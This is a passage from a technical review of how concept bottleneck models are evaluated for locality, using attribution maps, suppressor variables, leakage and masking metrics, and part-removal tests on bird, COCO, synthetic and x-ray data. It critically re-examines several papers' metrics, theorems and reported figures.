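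The theorem describes the worst case, and trained networks may behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple models and trained networks. For a family of very simple models, $a z^n - z$ with a random coefficient $a$, they prove that the sign of the score is wrong more than a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They shifted single features by up to 10% of their range, recorded whether the output changed, and checked whether the attribution scores had predicted it. IG and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and another method, LIME, often did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images.

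The image experiments set a harder task than the bird studies because they concern single pixels, and one pixel has very little effect on most predictions. A wing consists of thousands of pixels that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, so grouping doesn't remove the problem in principle, but their experiments provide little evidence about how often it occurs for something as large as a wing. The theorem also doesn't apply to a change that goes as far as the baseline, such as turning a white tail black when the baseline is black. IG can still be wrong about such a change, as in the earlier example with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that IG does no better than guessing.

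Correlated features lead to further impossibility results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores for each feature fail even on extremely simple functions if the features include one correlated group, and that scores for whole groups avoid this. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers rankings of features. If correlated features have opposite orders of importance in two equally good models, a ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them, so it cannot also be stable. For example, black wings and black tails often occur together in birds, so two training runs with the same accuracy might rely on different parts, and a correct map of one run would be misleading about the other. Furby and colleagues trained each bird model three times but made maps only for the best run.

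Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, which is more direct. They prove that with enough runs this detects a dependence with near certainty, provided there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. It can take a lot of computation. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are needed to detect, more than 90% of the time, an effect of more than 1% on the output when ten pixels change in brightness by 5%.

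### When a correct prediction needs the background

Even a perfectly accurate map can mislead a reader about whether the model is at fault, for example when the model uses a *suppressor variable*. This is a feature that has no statistical relation to the target by itself but improves predictions when combined with another feature, usually because it lets the model subtract noise.

Lighting provides an example. Suppose that a predictor for "black wing" uses two numbers, the average brightness of the wing, $x_1$, and that of the background, $x_2$. A black wing has a brightness of 0.1 in dim light and 0.5 in bright light, and a pale wing 0.5 in dim light and 0.9 in bright light. The background is 0.3 in dim light and 0.7 in bright light whatever the bird looks like. A wing brightness of 0.5 is therefore ambiguous. If the four cases are equally common, a predictor that uses only the wing is right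 at most 75% of the time. This one is always right:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 0.5 + 2.5\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

| Photograph | Wing $x_1$ | Background $x_2$ | Output $F$ | IG score of the wing | IG score of the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing, dim light | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black wing, bright light | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | −1.25 | 1.75 |
| Pale wing, dim light | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
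| Pale wing, bright light | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | −2.25 | 1.75 |

The IG scores use a black baseline, for which $F = 0.5$, so each pair adds up to 0.5 or −0.5. In both photographs of a black wing, the background has the highest score and the wing has a negative one. The background is equally bright for black and pale wings, so its brightness does not indicate wing color. A researcher who saw these maps would probably still conclude that the model had learned to associate black wings with some kind of scenery.

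*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for many popular attribution methods on a problem with two features whose noise is correlated, and finds that most of them give the suppressor a non-zero score. LRP and SHAP were among the methods that did so in the simulations of *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

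Whether this is a fault of the methods depends on what the user wants to know. In the example, the map correctly shows that the predictor depends on the background. If the background of the second photograph darkened from 0.7 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the output would fall from 1 to 0.5. Masking the background would reveal the same dependence, so switching from maps to masking does not help. The mistake is to infer from this dependence that the model has learned the wrong thing. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the related point that experts may not expect a suppressor to matter and may therefore distrust a model that is working well.

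Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as the smallest set of features that suffices to decide the concept. This region handles the example better than an outline of the wing would. In the second and third photographs, the wing's brightness is not enough to decide the concept, so the region has to include some of the background. Similarly, the region for "cardiomegaly" has to include the edges of the chest.

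Suppressors are still unlikely to explain most of what the bird maps show. With class-level labels, anything typical of the species is correlated with "black wing", so a predictor can use it directly, even when there is no lighting to correct for. It is hard to say how much suppressors matter in practice, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends using simulations that resemble the application to find out.

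### Looking for a shortcut without knowing what it is

Researchers often justify attribution maps on the grounds that a map could alert a user to a model that relies on a hospital's watermark instead of the patient's lungs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artefacts to training images so that the models would verifiably rely on them, then examined whether explanations revealed this reliance to someone who didn't know what the artefact was. They tried attribution maps, methods based on concepts, and methods that rank the training images by influence. None of the three was effective, especially for artefacts without a visible outline, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also indicated that models depended on an artefact when they didn't.

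*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may be effective after all. It proposes measuring how much explanations differ between a model that relies on a spurious signal and one that does not. This shows whether an explanation contains information about the signal, but a person looking at the explanation might still not notice it.

A CBM user has one advantage over the users in the 2022 experiments, which is that the concept's name indicates where the intended features are. The user can check whether the attribution map for "black wing" peaks at the wing without having to guess what to look for. But finding out what the predictor uses instead is as hard for a CBM user as it was for them. If the predictor relies on the general colour tone of photographs taken at sea, no single region of the map will show this.

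The false alarms are the more serious problem for the bird studies, because their main finding is that the maps show dependence on the wrong parts, and attribution maps can be wrong about this. Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2018 that people who see highlighted edges on a plausible part of an image are prone to confirmation bias. For example, the tern's "dagger-shaped bill" map seemed to match the bill until it was compared with the maps of other concepts.

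### Which inferences survive

Attribution maps can highlight the right pixels when a CBM uses them, so they are more informative than the harshest of these results suggest. Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on playing-card images that combined the cards in many ways, so no card was a reliable guide to another. The LRP maps then highlighted the correct card, which makes this result a positive control for LRP. The images with several objects in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* serve the same purpose for gradients and guided backpropagation.

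The control has limits. Cards are separate rectangles with sharp edges on a plain background, while a bird's wing merges into its back and its back into its tail, so a method that separates cards may still blur the parts of a bird. The control is strong evidence against the claim that LRP always produces the same map for every concept, but it doesn't measure how often LRP would spread relevance over a bird when the model actually predicted the wing concept from the wing.

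Put together, the objections and replies support some readings of a map and not others.

| Observation | Inference | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| IG scores outside the named part are not zero | The output depends on those pixels somewhere between baseline and photograph | Yes, by the definition of IG |
| IG scores outside the named part are high | Changing those pixels in this photograph would change the prediction | Only if a test on the image confirms it |
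| The named part is blank | The predictor does not use it | No |
| Two concepts have nearly identical maps | The predictor uses the same features for both | Perhaps, since shared layers and LRP rules can cause some of the similarity |
| The output depends on pixels outside the named part | The predictor has learned the concept wrongly | Only if those pixels are not needed to decide the concept |

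The inference in the first row is safe but weak, because it does not show how much the wing matters compared with the rest of the bird.

Comparing maps from two models gives stronger evidence than a single map. If the networks have the same architecture and a researcher applies the same method to the same image, edges, strong contrasts and the effects of the LRP rules are present in both maps, so they cannot easily explain a difference between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disputed results to choices that papers leave unstated, such as the baseline or the propagation rule, and this kind of comparison at least holds those choices fixed. The x-ray study compared models trained with instance-level and class-level labels in this way, and the maps differed clearly between concepts only with instance-level labels. The class-level models' nearly equal predicted values support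 the same conclusion without relying on maps. Objections to attribution methods also do not apply to the sparrow example, in which the predictors still reported the bill as short when it was hidden.

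## Changing the pixels outside a concept's region

If a predictor for "black wing" uses only the wing, its output should stay the same when the rest of the photograph changes. Raman and colleagues tested this by altering images and recording how each predicted concept changed, so their results do not depend on an attribution method. An earlier paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (Raman et al., 2023), distinguished two kinds of locality. A concept is spatially local if a fixed subset of the features determines it, and semantically local if it correlates with only a fixed subset of the other concepts. The later paper mostly measures spatial locality but also includes a theorem about correlated concepts.

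### Three ways to change an image

Raman and colleagues use three metrics, all based on the local region $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$, the smallest set of pixels that suffices to decide concept $j$. *Locality leakage* is the largest change in a predicted concept that is possible without touching its region, averaged over the $k$ concepts:

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \;\max_{x' :\; x'_a = x_a \text{ for all } a \in \mathcal{L}_j(x)} \big| g_j(x') - g_j(x) \big|$$

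The search for the altered image $x'$ uses projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that changes $g_j$ fastest and restores those inside the region after each step. The other pixels can change by any amount. The search may miss the best $x'$, so the measured leakage is a lower bound on the true maximum. Locality leakage differs from concept leakage, which concerns information in the predicted values, not the pixels they come from.

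*Locality intervention* uses only images from the dataset. It compares image $x^{(i)}$ with every other image in which concept $j$ has the same true value, and takes the largest difference in the prediction:

$$\max_{l \,:\; c_j^{(l)} = c_j^{(i)}} \big| g_j(x^{(l)}) - g_j(x^{(i)}) \big|$$

The score is the maximum of this quantity over all concepts. It rises if a predictor's output for "square on the left" changes when only the shape on the right changes.

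*Locality masking* replaces a whole region with a constant value. Let $x^{\setminus j}$ be the image after masking the region of concept $j$. The relevant and irrelevant masking scores are the averages, over concepts and images, of

$$\big| g_j(x^{\setminus j}) - g_j(x) \big| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \big| g_j(x^{\setminus j'}) - g_j(x) \big|,$$

where $j'$ is a concept with a different region. Raman and colleagues expect a predictor that respects locality to have a high relevant score and an irrelevant score near zero.

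They apply leakage and intervention only to synthetic images. On photographs, searching for the worst case produces images unlike any in the dataset, and pairs that differ in only one respect are hard to find.

### Squares and triangles

The synthetic images show one, two, four or eight objects on a white background, each a square or a triangle in its own part of the image. The one-object version also has a second object that no concept describes. The shapes are independent of one another, so using pixels outside a concept's region does not make a predictor more accurate. Raman and colleagues trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers on these images and averaged the results over three training runs.

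Leakage was at least 0.4 in every setting and above 0.9 for seven layers. They interpret 0.4 as meaning that predictions can be changed in at least 40% of cases. However, an average change of 0.4 could also mean that every prediction falls from 0.95 to 0.55, in which case no concept switches from present to absent. A score close to 1 doesn't have this ambiguity, because nearly every prediction must have moved from one end of the scale to the other.

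Leakage rose with the number of layers, except with eight objects, where it was high in every network. The deeper networks were also wider, so Raman and colleagues repeated the test with networks that all had about 2.68 million parameters. Depth still increased leakage, as it did when they held the *receptive field* (the area of the image that can influence one neuron) constant. In that last comparison, leakage was below 0.8 with six layers and reached 1.0 with seven.

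Fully connected networks did not follow this pattern. With five neurons per layer, average leakage was 0.63 for one layer, 0.59 for two and 0.49 for three, although the standard deviations were 0.30 or more. Depth may matter only for convolutional networks, or differences between runs may hide its effect in fully connected ones.

The number of shape combinations in the training set affects the intervention score. Four objects with two possible shapes give 16 combinations. Networks trained on half of them got 25% of concept predictions wrong, and the intervention score reached zero only when networks were trained on about 75%, or 12 combinations. Every network fitted its training combinations perfectly, so more images of the same combinations would not have helped. Furby and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their class-level x-rays.

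### Attempts to lower the leakage

Raman and colleagues tried many changes to training, mostly on the seven-layer network, and none removed the leakage without costing accuracy:

- Independent and joint training both gave a leakage of 1.00 with perfect concept accuracy.
- Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered leakage and accuracy together.
- Training for longer raised both.
- Adversarial training left the leakage of deep networks at 0.8 or above, and increased it in shallow ones.
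- Pruning, which deletes small weights, helped only in networks with few layers. In larger ones, accuracy fell before leakage did.

Some of these failures are less informative than they look. According to an appendix, every synthetic image has the same final label. Joint training would then give $g$ no information about the label to encode, so both training methods should produce the same result. The adversarial training penalised changes in the predicted label $f(g(x))$, not in the concept values. Concept values can change a great deal without affecting the label, so adversarial training on the concepts themselves might still work.

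They also tested two methods that other researchers had proposed for making CBMs more robust. One first trains $g$ alone and then trains both predictors jointly at a lower learning rate. The other gives extra weight to training images that contain only one of two strongly correlated concepts. Neither reduced leakage on the synthetic images or raised the relevant masking score on photographs.

### Why the metrics can disagree

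The seven-layer network has a leakage of 1.000, the worst possible score, which suggests that its predictions depend heavily on pixels outside the concept's region. Its masking scores, 0.500 for the relevant region and 0.052 for irrelevant ones, suggest instead that the predictions depend mostly on the right object.

A relevant score of 0.500 is as high as one could expect here. Once a mask hides an object, nothing else in the image reveals its shape, so the new output is unrelated to the true value. Suppose that squares and triangles are equally common, that the network was right before masking, and that it outputs $q$ afterwards. The average change is then

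$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $q$ is. Any accurate predictor would therefore score 0.5 on these images, and only the irrelevant score can tell one from another. The network's irrelevant score of 0.052 is low.

A small invented predictor shows how a low irrelevant score can go with extreme leakage. Let $s$ be 1 if the region contains a square, −1 if it contains a triangle and 0 if it is blank. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of 5,000 pixels each, evenly mixed over the rest of the image, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The predictor for "square" is

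$$g(x) = \sigma\Big( 6s + 0.002 \Big( \sum_{p \in A} x_p - \sum_{p \in B} x_p \Big) \Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. In an ordinary image the two sums nearly cancel, and only the shape matters.

| Image of a square | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.998 | |
| Square masked | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Another object masked | 0.998 | 0 |
| All pixels in $A$ turned black, the rest left white | 0.018 | 0.98 |

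The last image is a fine speckle that gradient ascent would easily produce but that would not appear in the dataset. It resembles an adversarial example, an image altered specifically to make a network fail, and ordinary networks are known to be vulnerable to these. High leakage therefore shows that someone can control a prediction by changing pixels outside the region, but not that the model relies on those pixels when it predicts the concept in ordinary images.

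Raman and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the search with a penalty that kept the pixels outside the region close to white, the background colour. Leakage fell as the penalty grew but could remain high in images with little visible distortion. The weakness is therefore more worrying in practice, because an attacker could exploit it without obvious changes. But these images are still designed to mislead the network, and a faint speckle would also have some effect on the invented predictor.

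The intervention score avoids artificial images, but its formula requires only that the concept's true value stay the same, not the pixels in the region. Two photographs of birds with black wings can show the wings from different angles, in different light and at different sizes, so the predicted values may differ even if the predictor uses only the wing. This is less of a concern for the published results, because the squares and triangles are much more uniform.

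The score can also fail to detect that a predictor uses the wrong pixels. If a predictor outputs the correct value on every image in the comparison, any two images with the same true value get the same output, and the score is zero. On the six poker hands of Furby and colleagues, for example, a predictor that detects the Two of Hearts from the Four would have a perfect intervention score. The metric can detect this error only if the comparison includes a new hand that has one of the two cards without the other. In the experiment on shape combinations, a score of zero therefore means that the networks handled the unseen combinations correctly, but it does not measure how they respond to pixels that never varied.

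*Purity scores*, which measure how much a predicted concept reveals about other concepts, can also miss leakage from outside a concept's region. Raman and colleagues calculated two of these scores for their synthetic models. The Oracle Impurity Score was 0.05 to 0.10 and the Niche Impurity Score was 0.41 to 0.47, which they take as a sign that the concept values contain little unwanted information. Yet leakage varied widely between the three-layer and seven-layer networks. Both scores compare predicted concept values with true ones on unaltered images, and neither uses image regions.

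Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of the locality paper, cites its findings alongside work on concept leakage. But the independently trained network had a locality leakage of 1.00 even though its rounded outputs would have no concept leakage, because its concept accuracy was perfect.

### Masks on birds and everyday objects

For photographs, Raman and colleagues used CUB and COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday scenes. They chose ten kinds of object from COCO, such as forks and broccoli, as the concepts, and selected 2,621 images that each contain at least two of them. They used COCO's bounding box around each object as the region to mask. CUB has only one labelled point per body part, so they drew a circle around that point with a radius of 30% of the image's side, about 90 pixels in a 299-pixel image. They then removed from the circle any pixel closer to another part's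 point. They trained an Inception-v3 concept predictor jointly with the label predictor.

| Data | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, seven layers | 0.500 | 0.052 | 0.448 |
| CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

On CUB, predictions were almost the same whether the mask covered the named part or some other part. Raman and colleagues conclude that the predictors use the whole image rather than the local region.

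The relevant score for CUB is harder to interpret than it seems, because most bird concepts are absent from most photographs. Suppose that a share $p$ of the concepts is present, and that a predictor is always right when it sees the part and outputs $q$ when it doesn't. Its relevant score is

$$p\,(1 - q) + (1 - p)\,q.$$

Because only one concept in ten is present, a predictor that depends entirely on the named part and outputs "absent" whenever a mask hides it would score only 0.1. If it output the base rate of 0.1 instead, it would score 0.18. The measured 0.113 is therefore not by itself evidence that the predictors don't use the named part. The irrelevant score is better evidence, because it should be near zero for a predictor that uses only the concept's region, whatever the base rate.

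The irregular shapes of bird parts could account for some of that score. A wing extends far beyond its labelled point, and many of its pixels may be closer to the point for the back or the belly. Masking the back can therefore hide part of the wing, while masking the wing leaves that part visible. Both errors make the two scores more alike. The boxes in COCO fit their objects better, and the gap between the scores is larger there, though still small.

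Masks also create images unlike any in the training set. A black disc on a photograph may change predictions for parts all over the bird simply because the image is unfamiliar. For colour concepts, the colour of the mask is also a problem. Even if a predictor uses only the wing, a black mask over a white wing may make it predict a black wing, and a black mask over a black wing may change nothing.

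Raman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with masks in the average colour of the whole dataset. The average colour of a single photograph could give the answer away, since it would be bluish for a blue bird. Predictions changed less than with black masks, but the pattern was the same. For example, masking the throat still affected predictions about the tail's colour, and masking the back still had little effect on predictions about the back. Raman and colleagues argue that the mean colour keeps the masked images within the training distribution. This is true of the colour at most, because a uniform disc in the middle of a bird is unfamiliar in any colour.

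They also varied the size of the mask for the colour and shape of the tail, from 1% to 30% of the image's side. For this test they masked everything within the circle, even pixels closer to another part, and counted only predictions with at least 75% confidence. Larger masks changed the predictions more, as expected. But in one example, the predictor was still confident about the tail's colour when a mask with a radius of 15% hid the tail completely. A badly fitting mask can't explain that. The low base rate could still explain part of the result if the confident predictions include predictions that a concept is absent, because "blue tail: absent" remains a good guess when the tail is hidden.

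The class-level labels of CUB make this stability likely, because they mark a black tail as present even in a photograph where a branch hides it. A predictor would therefore have a lower loss if it kept its output when the tail disappeared. Raman and colleagues mention hidden parts as a possible cause. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the class-level labels with the original annotations of each photograph and found that the two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They argue that a model can reach a concept accuracy well above this level only by predicting what is typical of the species. Some of the disagreement is annotation error, but concept accuracies of 95% or more on CUB are still far above 82%.

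A different test masks the background, which lies outside the local region of every bird concept. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), this reduced the concept accuracy of a new model, LD-CBM, by 5.45% on CUB and by 2.75% each on AwA2 (animals) and CelebA (faces). Accuracy fell more for the models it was compared with. LD-CBM's results suggest that the background contributes a little to concept predictions, which is consistent with the saliency maps that mostly covered the bird. Masking the background cannot show whether a predictor confuses one part of the bird with another.

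### Newer kinds of concept bottleneck model

Raman and colleagues also tested three newer designs. A *concept embedding model* (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which gives the label predictor more information. A *probabilistic CBM* (ProbCBM) estimates how uncertain each concept is. A *label-free CBM* replaces human concept labels with a vision-language model, trained on images and text.

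On the synthetic images, CEMs and ProbCBMs had less leakage than the seven-layer CBM and about as much as a four-layer one, and ProbCBMs had the least. On CUB, however, their masking scores were small for both relevant and irrelevant regions. Saralajew and colleagues summarise these as changes of at most 3.5 percentage points. Masking either kind of region also barely affected label-free CBMs.

Raman and colleagues advise practitioners to prefer CEMs and ProbCBMs where locality matters. The lower leakage supports this advice, but the masking scores do not. A predictor that gave the same output for every image would detect nothing, yet it would get perfect scores of 0 for both leakage and irrelevant masking. Low sensitivity outside the region is good only if the model is clearly sensitive inside it, and on CUB these models are not. Raman and colleagues also say ProbCBMs have a higher masking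 gap on COCO, but only the ratio between the two scores is higher, not the difference. When both scores are small, a tiny difference can produce a high ratio.

Saralajew and colleagues interpret the small masking scores as insensitivity to the concept's own region, and their own test of a CEM on CUB supports this. Blurring the part that a concept names lowered the concept's predicted value by 0.034 on average, only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. They tested only concepts labelled present, so the low base rate of bird concepts cannot explain the small fall. They also report a test from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of a concept's value after its region was deleted.

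A model can use a part and still predict the same concept when that part is masked, as the earlier example with two sufficient inputs showed. CEMs and ProbCBMs could therefore get their masking scores while using the wing together with several substitutes for it, which would also be a failure of locality.

The designs were also tested with different networks, which weakens the comparison between them. The CEMs used a ResNet-50 and the ProbCBMs a ResNet-18, while the ordinary CBMs on synthetic images were plain convolutional networks of up to seven layers. The lower leakage might therefore come from the network rather than from how the model represents concepts. If depth increases leakage, though, it is odd that a network with 50 layers does as well as one with four. Perhaps gradient ascent is less successful at finding the worst case in the deeper network.

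The size of a change also depends on the scale of a model's outputs. Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing raw changes between models whose scores have different ranges, and compare only the effects of different masks within each model. Raw changes can also mislead when all the models' outputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one model outputs 0.95 for present and 0.05 for absent, while a less confident one outputs 0.7 and 0.3. If a change outside the region makes both models switch from present to absent, the first model's output changes by 0.9 and the second's by only 0.4. The second model looks more than twice as good, although it makes the same mistake. This could favour ProbCBMs, which are built to express uncertainty.

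### Predicting one concept from the others

Raman and colleagues also prove a result, Theorem 6.1, about when a predictor can be accurate without using the concept's own region at all. Suppose that a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another concept, $c_j$. Call it a *clue* if a known concept $c_i$ having the value $r$ makes it likely that $c_j$ has the value $q$. Suppose that there are $s$ such clues, and that each satisfies

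$$P(c_j = q \mid c_i = r) \ge 1 - \alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(c_i = r) \ge \beta.$$

So each clue is wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, and applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of images. The theorem states that some predictor uses only the known concepts and has an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s.$$

The proof constructs a predictor that goes through the clues in order and outputs the value that the first applicable clue points to. If none applies, it outputs "absent". When a clue applies, the output is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. The probability that none of the $s$ clues applies is at most $(1-\beta)^s$, so even if the output is always wrong in that case, the total error is at most $\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$.

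For example, take five clues that are each right 95% of the time and each apply to half of the images. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 5$, the bound is

$$0.05 + 0.5^5 = 0.05 + 0.031 \approx 0.081.$$

The predictor would be right on about 92% of images without looking at the pixels of the concept it predicts.

However, the proof multiplies the probabilities that the separate clues do not apply, as if the known concepts were independent, and the theorem does not state this condition. It also assumes that a clue is no less reliable when the earlier ones have failed. Without these assumptions the bound can be wrong. Suppose that the five known concepts always have the same value, "present" in half of the images. When they are present, $c_j$ is present 95% of the time, and when they are absent, $c_j$ is present half of the time. All the stated conditions hold with the same numbers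 as before. But the five clues amount to one, and the lowest possible error is

$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.275,$$

more than three times the bound.

The example is less interesting if the clues are independent. Two independent clues that each apply to half of the images both apply to a quarter of them. If they pointed to opposite values of $c_j$, one of them would be wrong whenever both apply, which is impossible if each is right 95% of the time. All five clues must therefore point to the same value, say "present". Under the proof's assumptions, $c_j$ is then present in at least about 92% of images, and a predictor that always answered "present" would satisfy the same bound.

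The theorem's main point still holds in a simpler form that doesn't assume independence. If "black wing" and "black tail" have the same value in 95% of photographs, a predictor can output the value of one for the other and be wrong only 5% of the time. This is close to the situation on CUB, where body parts often match in colour.

Raman and colleagues connect the theorem with their leakage results because it includes both the strength of the correlations and the number of concepts. But the theorem cannot explain those results, because leakage was high even though the shapes in the synthetic images were independent. It applies better to the masking scores on CUB, where the other parts of a bird contain information about the hidden part. Even there, it proves only that an accurate predictor of this kind exists, not that training produces it.

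## Removing or replacing the part a concept names

If someone recolours a bird's black wing, the predicted value of "black wing" should fall, and predictions about the bill and tail should stay the same. This is a more direct test than changing the rest of the photograph, because a predictor whose output never changes would fail it.

Researchers can remove the part a concept names or replace it. Removing the part leaves a gap in the image that no real bird has, and researchers have to fill it with something. Replacing the part produces a realistic image with a known correct label. For example, if researchers change a blue crown to yellow, the label for "blue crown" changes from true to false. However, replacement requires manual editing or an image generator.

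### Birds without bills and signs without digits

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) introduced a measure for removal tests called *concept removal accuracy*. It is the share of correct "present" predictions that change to "absent" after the concept is removed from the image. Because the measure covers only present concepts, the low base rate of bird concepts does not distort it the way it distorts the masking scores of Raman and colleagues.

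Heidemann and colleagues had to edit real photographs by hand, so they give examples for these rather than a score. They trained five Inception-v3 concept predictors on the usual 112 bird concepts. After they erased the bill from one photograph, the models still predicted "black bill", "bill shorter than head" and "all-purpose bill" with high confidence. Two of these predictions remained confident even after they removed the whole head.

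They also trained models on German traffic signs, where the digits 1 and 2 are separate concepts with a correlation of 0.64. Erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed either prediction, while erasing the 2 changed both. This suggests that the models detected the 1 mostly from the 2. But the outputs after erasing the 2 varied widely between training runs, and in some runs neither digit seemed to matter.

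Heidemann and colleagues also compared accuracy on images that contain exactly one of a pair of concepts with accuracy on images that contain both or neither. A predictor that uses one concept as a proxy for the other should do worse when only one is present. Accuracy fell for the 2 and hardly changed for the 1, although the edited signs had suggested that the 1 was the problem. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features of the signs played a part. On the bird photographs, which have many more usable pairs, the accuracy gap was widest for pairs with correlations close to 1 or −1.

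### Shapes that always appear together

To control the correlation, Heidemann and colleagues generated images of two to four 3D objects each. The concepts are six shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces). For every pair of shapes, they made a training set in which the two always appear together or not at all. They then tested the models on images without this correlation.

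| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Cone and torus | 67.2% | 77.5% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |

The accuracies near 44% are what one would expect if the model had learned only the torus and used it for both concepts. Suppose that the test images contain two, three or four different shapes, equally often. A predictor that outputs "icosphere" whenever it detects a torus is right if both shapes are present or both are absent. With $n$ of the six shapes in the image, the probability of this is

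$$\frac{n(n-1) + (6-n)(5-n)}{30},$$

which is 0.47, 0.40 and 0.47 for two, three and four shapes, or 0.44 on average. In other pairs, such as the cube and the sphere, the model learned both shapes partly.

Accuracy for the icosphere fell only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, though it fell at weaker correlations when there was less training data. For one model, trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89, concept removal accuracy revealed a problem that an ordinary test set with the same correlation did not show. Uncorrelated test images confirmed that the model predicted the icosphere poorly. This is good evidence that the removal test can detect a real fault, at least in clean synthetic images.

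A correlation between two shapes could also lower accuracy for a third. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy for the cylinder dropped to 77.2%, probably because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the model no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder's accuracy to 98.3%, but the main problem remained, because accuracy for the two correlated shapes was still about as low overall. Giving more weight to images with only one of the correlated shapes improved accuracy for those shapes, for example from 71.9% to 80.6% for the icosphere at a correlation of 0.94. Raman and colleagues later found that this weighting did not reduce locality leakage.

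### Masking one part, then all but one

In his thesis, Furby extended concept removal accuracy from single concepts to pairs. Let $T_i$ be the set of images in which the model correctly predicts concept $i$ as present, and let $x^{\setminus j}$ be image $x$ with the part for concept $j$ masked. Each entry of his matrix is the share of predictions for concept $i$ that change to "absent":

$$R_{i|j} = \frac{\big|\{x \in T_i : g_i(x^{\setminus j}) < 0.5\}\big|}{|T_i|}$$

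Each row stands for a masked concept and each column for a predicted one. Ideally, the diagonal entries are 1 because masking a part removes its own concept, and all other entries are 0.

Furby also made a second matrix by masking all the parts that concepts name except one. This helps identify predictors that can use either of two parts, which can't be detected by masking only one part. The table shows the expected output for "black wing" on a bird with a black wing and a black tail, assuming the mask hides the colour completely.

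| Part the predictor uses | Wing masked | Tail masked | Only the wing left | Only the tail left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | absent | present | present | absent |
| Tail | present | absent | absent | present |
| Either one | present | present | present | present |

All of Furby's masks were black. On the playing cards they covered a whole card, and on the x-rays they followed the radiologists' outlines. For the birds, he drew circles around the labelled points, with a radius of either all or half of the distance to the nearest other part. These circles vary with the size and pose of the bird, unlike those of Raman and colleagues, which depend on the size of the image.

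The card models came close to the ideal in both matrices when the training images combined the cards in many ways. Some of these datasets had mild correlations between cards, which made little difference. This fits Heidemann and colleagues' finding that only high correlations did much harm.

When the training images contained only six fixed hands, the results were much worse. The prediction for the Two of Hearts never changed, either with a single mask or when the masks left only one card visible, like the predictor in the last row of the table. The prediction for the Ten of Hearts changed when Furby masked other cards. A few predictors mostly used the right card, such as the one for the Four of Clubs, a card that appears in more than one hand, with different cards each time.

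On the bird photographs, the single masks changed only 13.1% of the predictions with full-sized circles and 5.8% with half-sized ones. The rate was similar whichever part the mask covered, except for six concepts for the bird's main colour. Their masks cover most of the bird and changed nearly every prediction, which accounts for part of the 13.1%. When the masks left only one part visible, most predictions changed to "absent". These results suggest that the predictors use many parts of the bird and don't need any particular one.

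Some predictions, such as "black underparts", did not change under any mask in the second matrix. The masks were black, so they did not hide the color of black feathers.

### How often the x-ray predictions changed

For x-ray models with instance-level labels, Furby reports that predictions responded to masking the intended features "just over 40% of the time". This figure is probably too high. He summarised the diagonal by its mean squared distance from 1, which was between 0.5 and 0.6, and appears to have subtracted that error from 1. This gives the average share of changed predictions only if every diagonal entry is either 0 or 1. If all concepts instead had the same share $R$, an error of 0.58 would mean

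$$(1 - R)^2 = 0.58, \qquad R = 1 - \sqrt{0.58} \approx 0.24.$$

The true average could therefore be from about 24% to 42%. Furby's corresponding figures for birds, 10% to just over 20%, may have the same problem. If so, the averages could be as low as 5% and 11%, close to the overall rates of 5.8% and 13.1%.

A single mask hardly changed the predictions of the class-level x-ray models, and most predictions also stayed the same when only one finding remained visible. This is consistent with the models' saliency maps, which were nearly identical for different concepts.

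"Support devices" looked best among the instance-level concepts. Masking a device often changed the prediction for that concept without changing the others. However, the x-ray models that Furby and colleagues used for their saliency maps tended to score images without devices higher than images with them, with an AUC of about 0.2. Concept removal accuracy is calculated only from correct detections, so it can be high even for a predictor that misses most devices. Other concepts had too few examples for a reliable result; fractures, for instance, appeared in only six test images.

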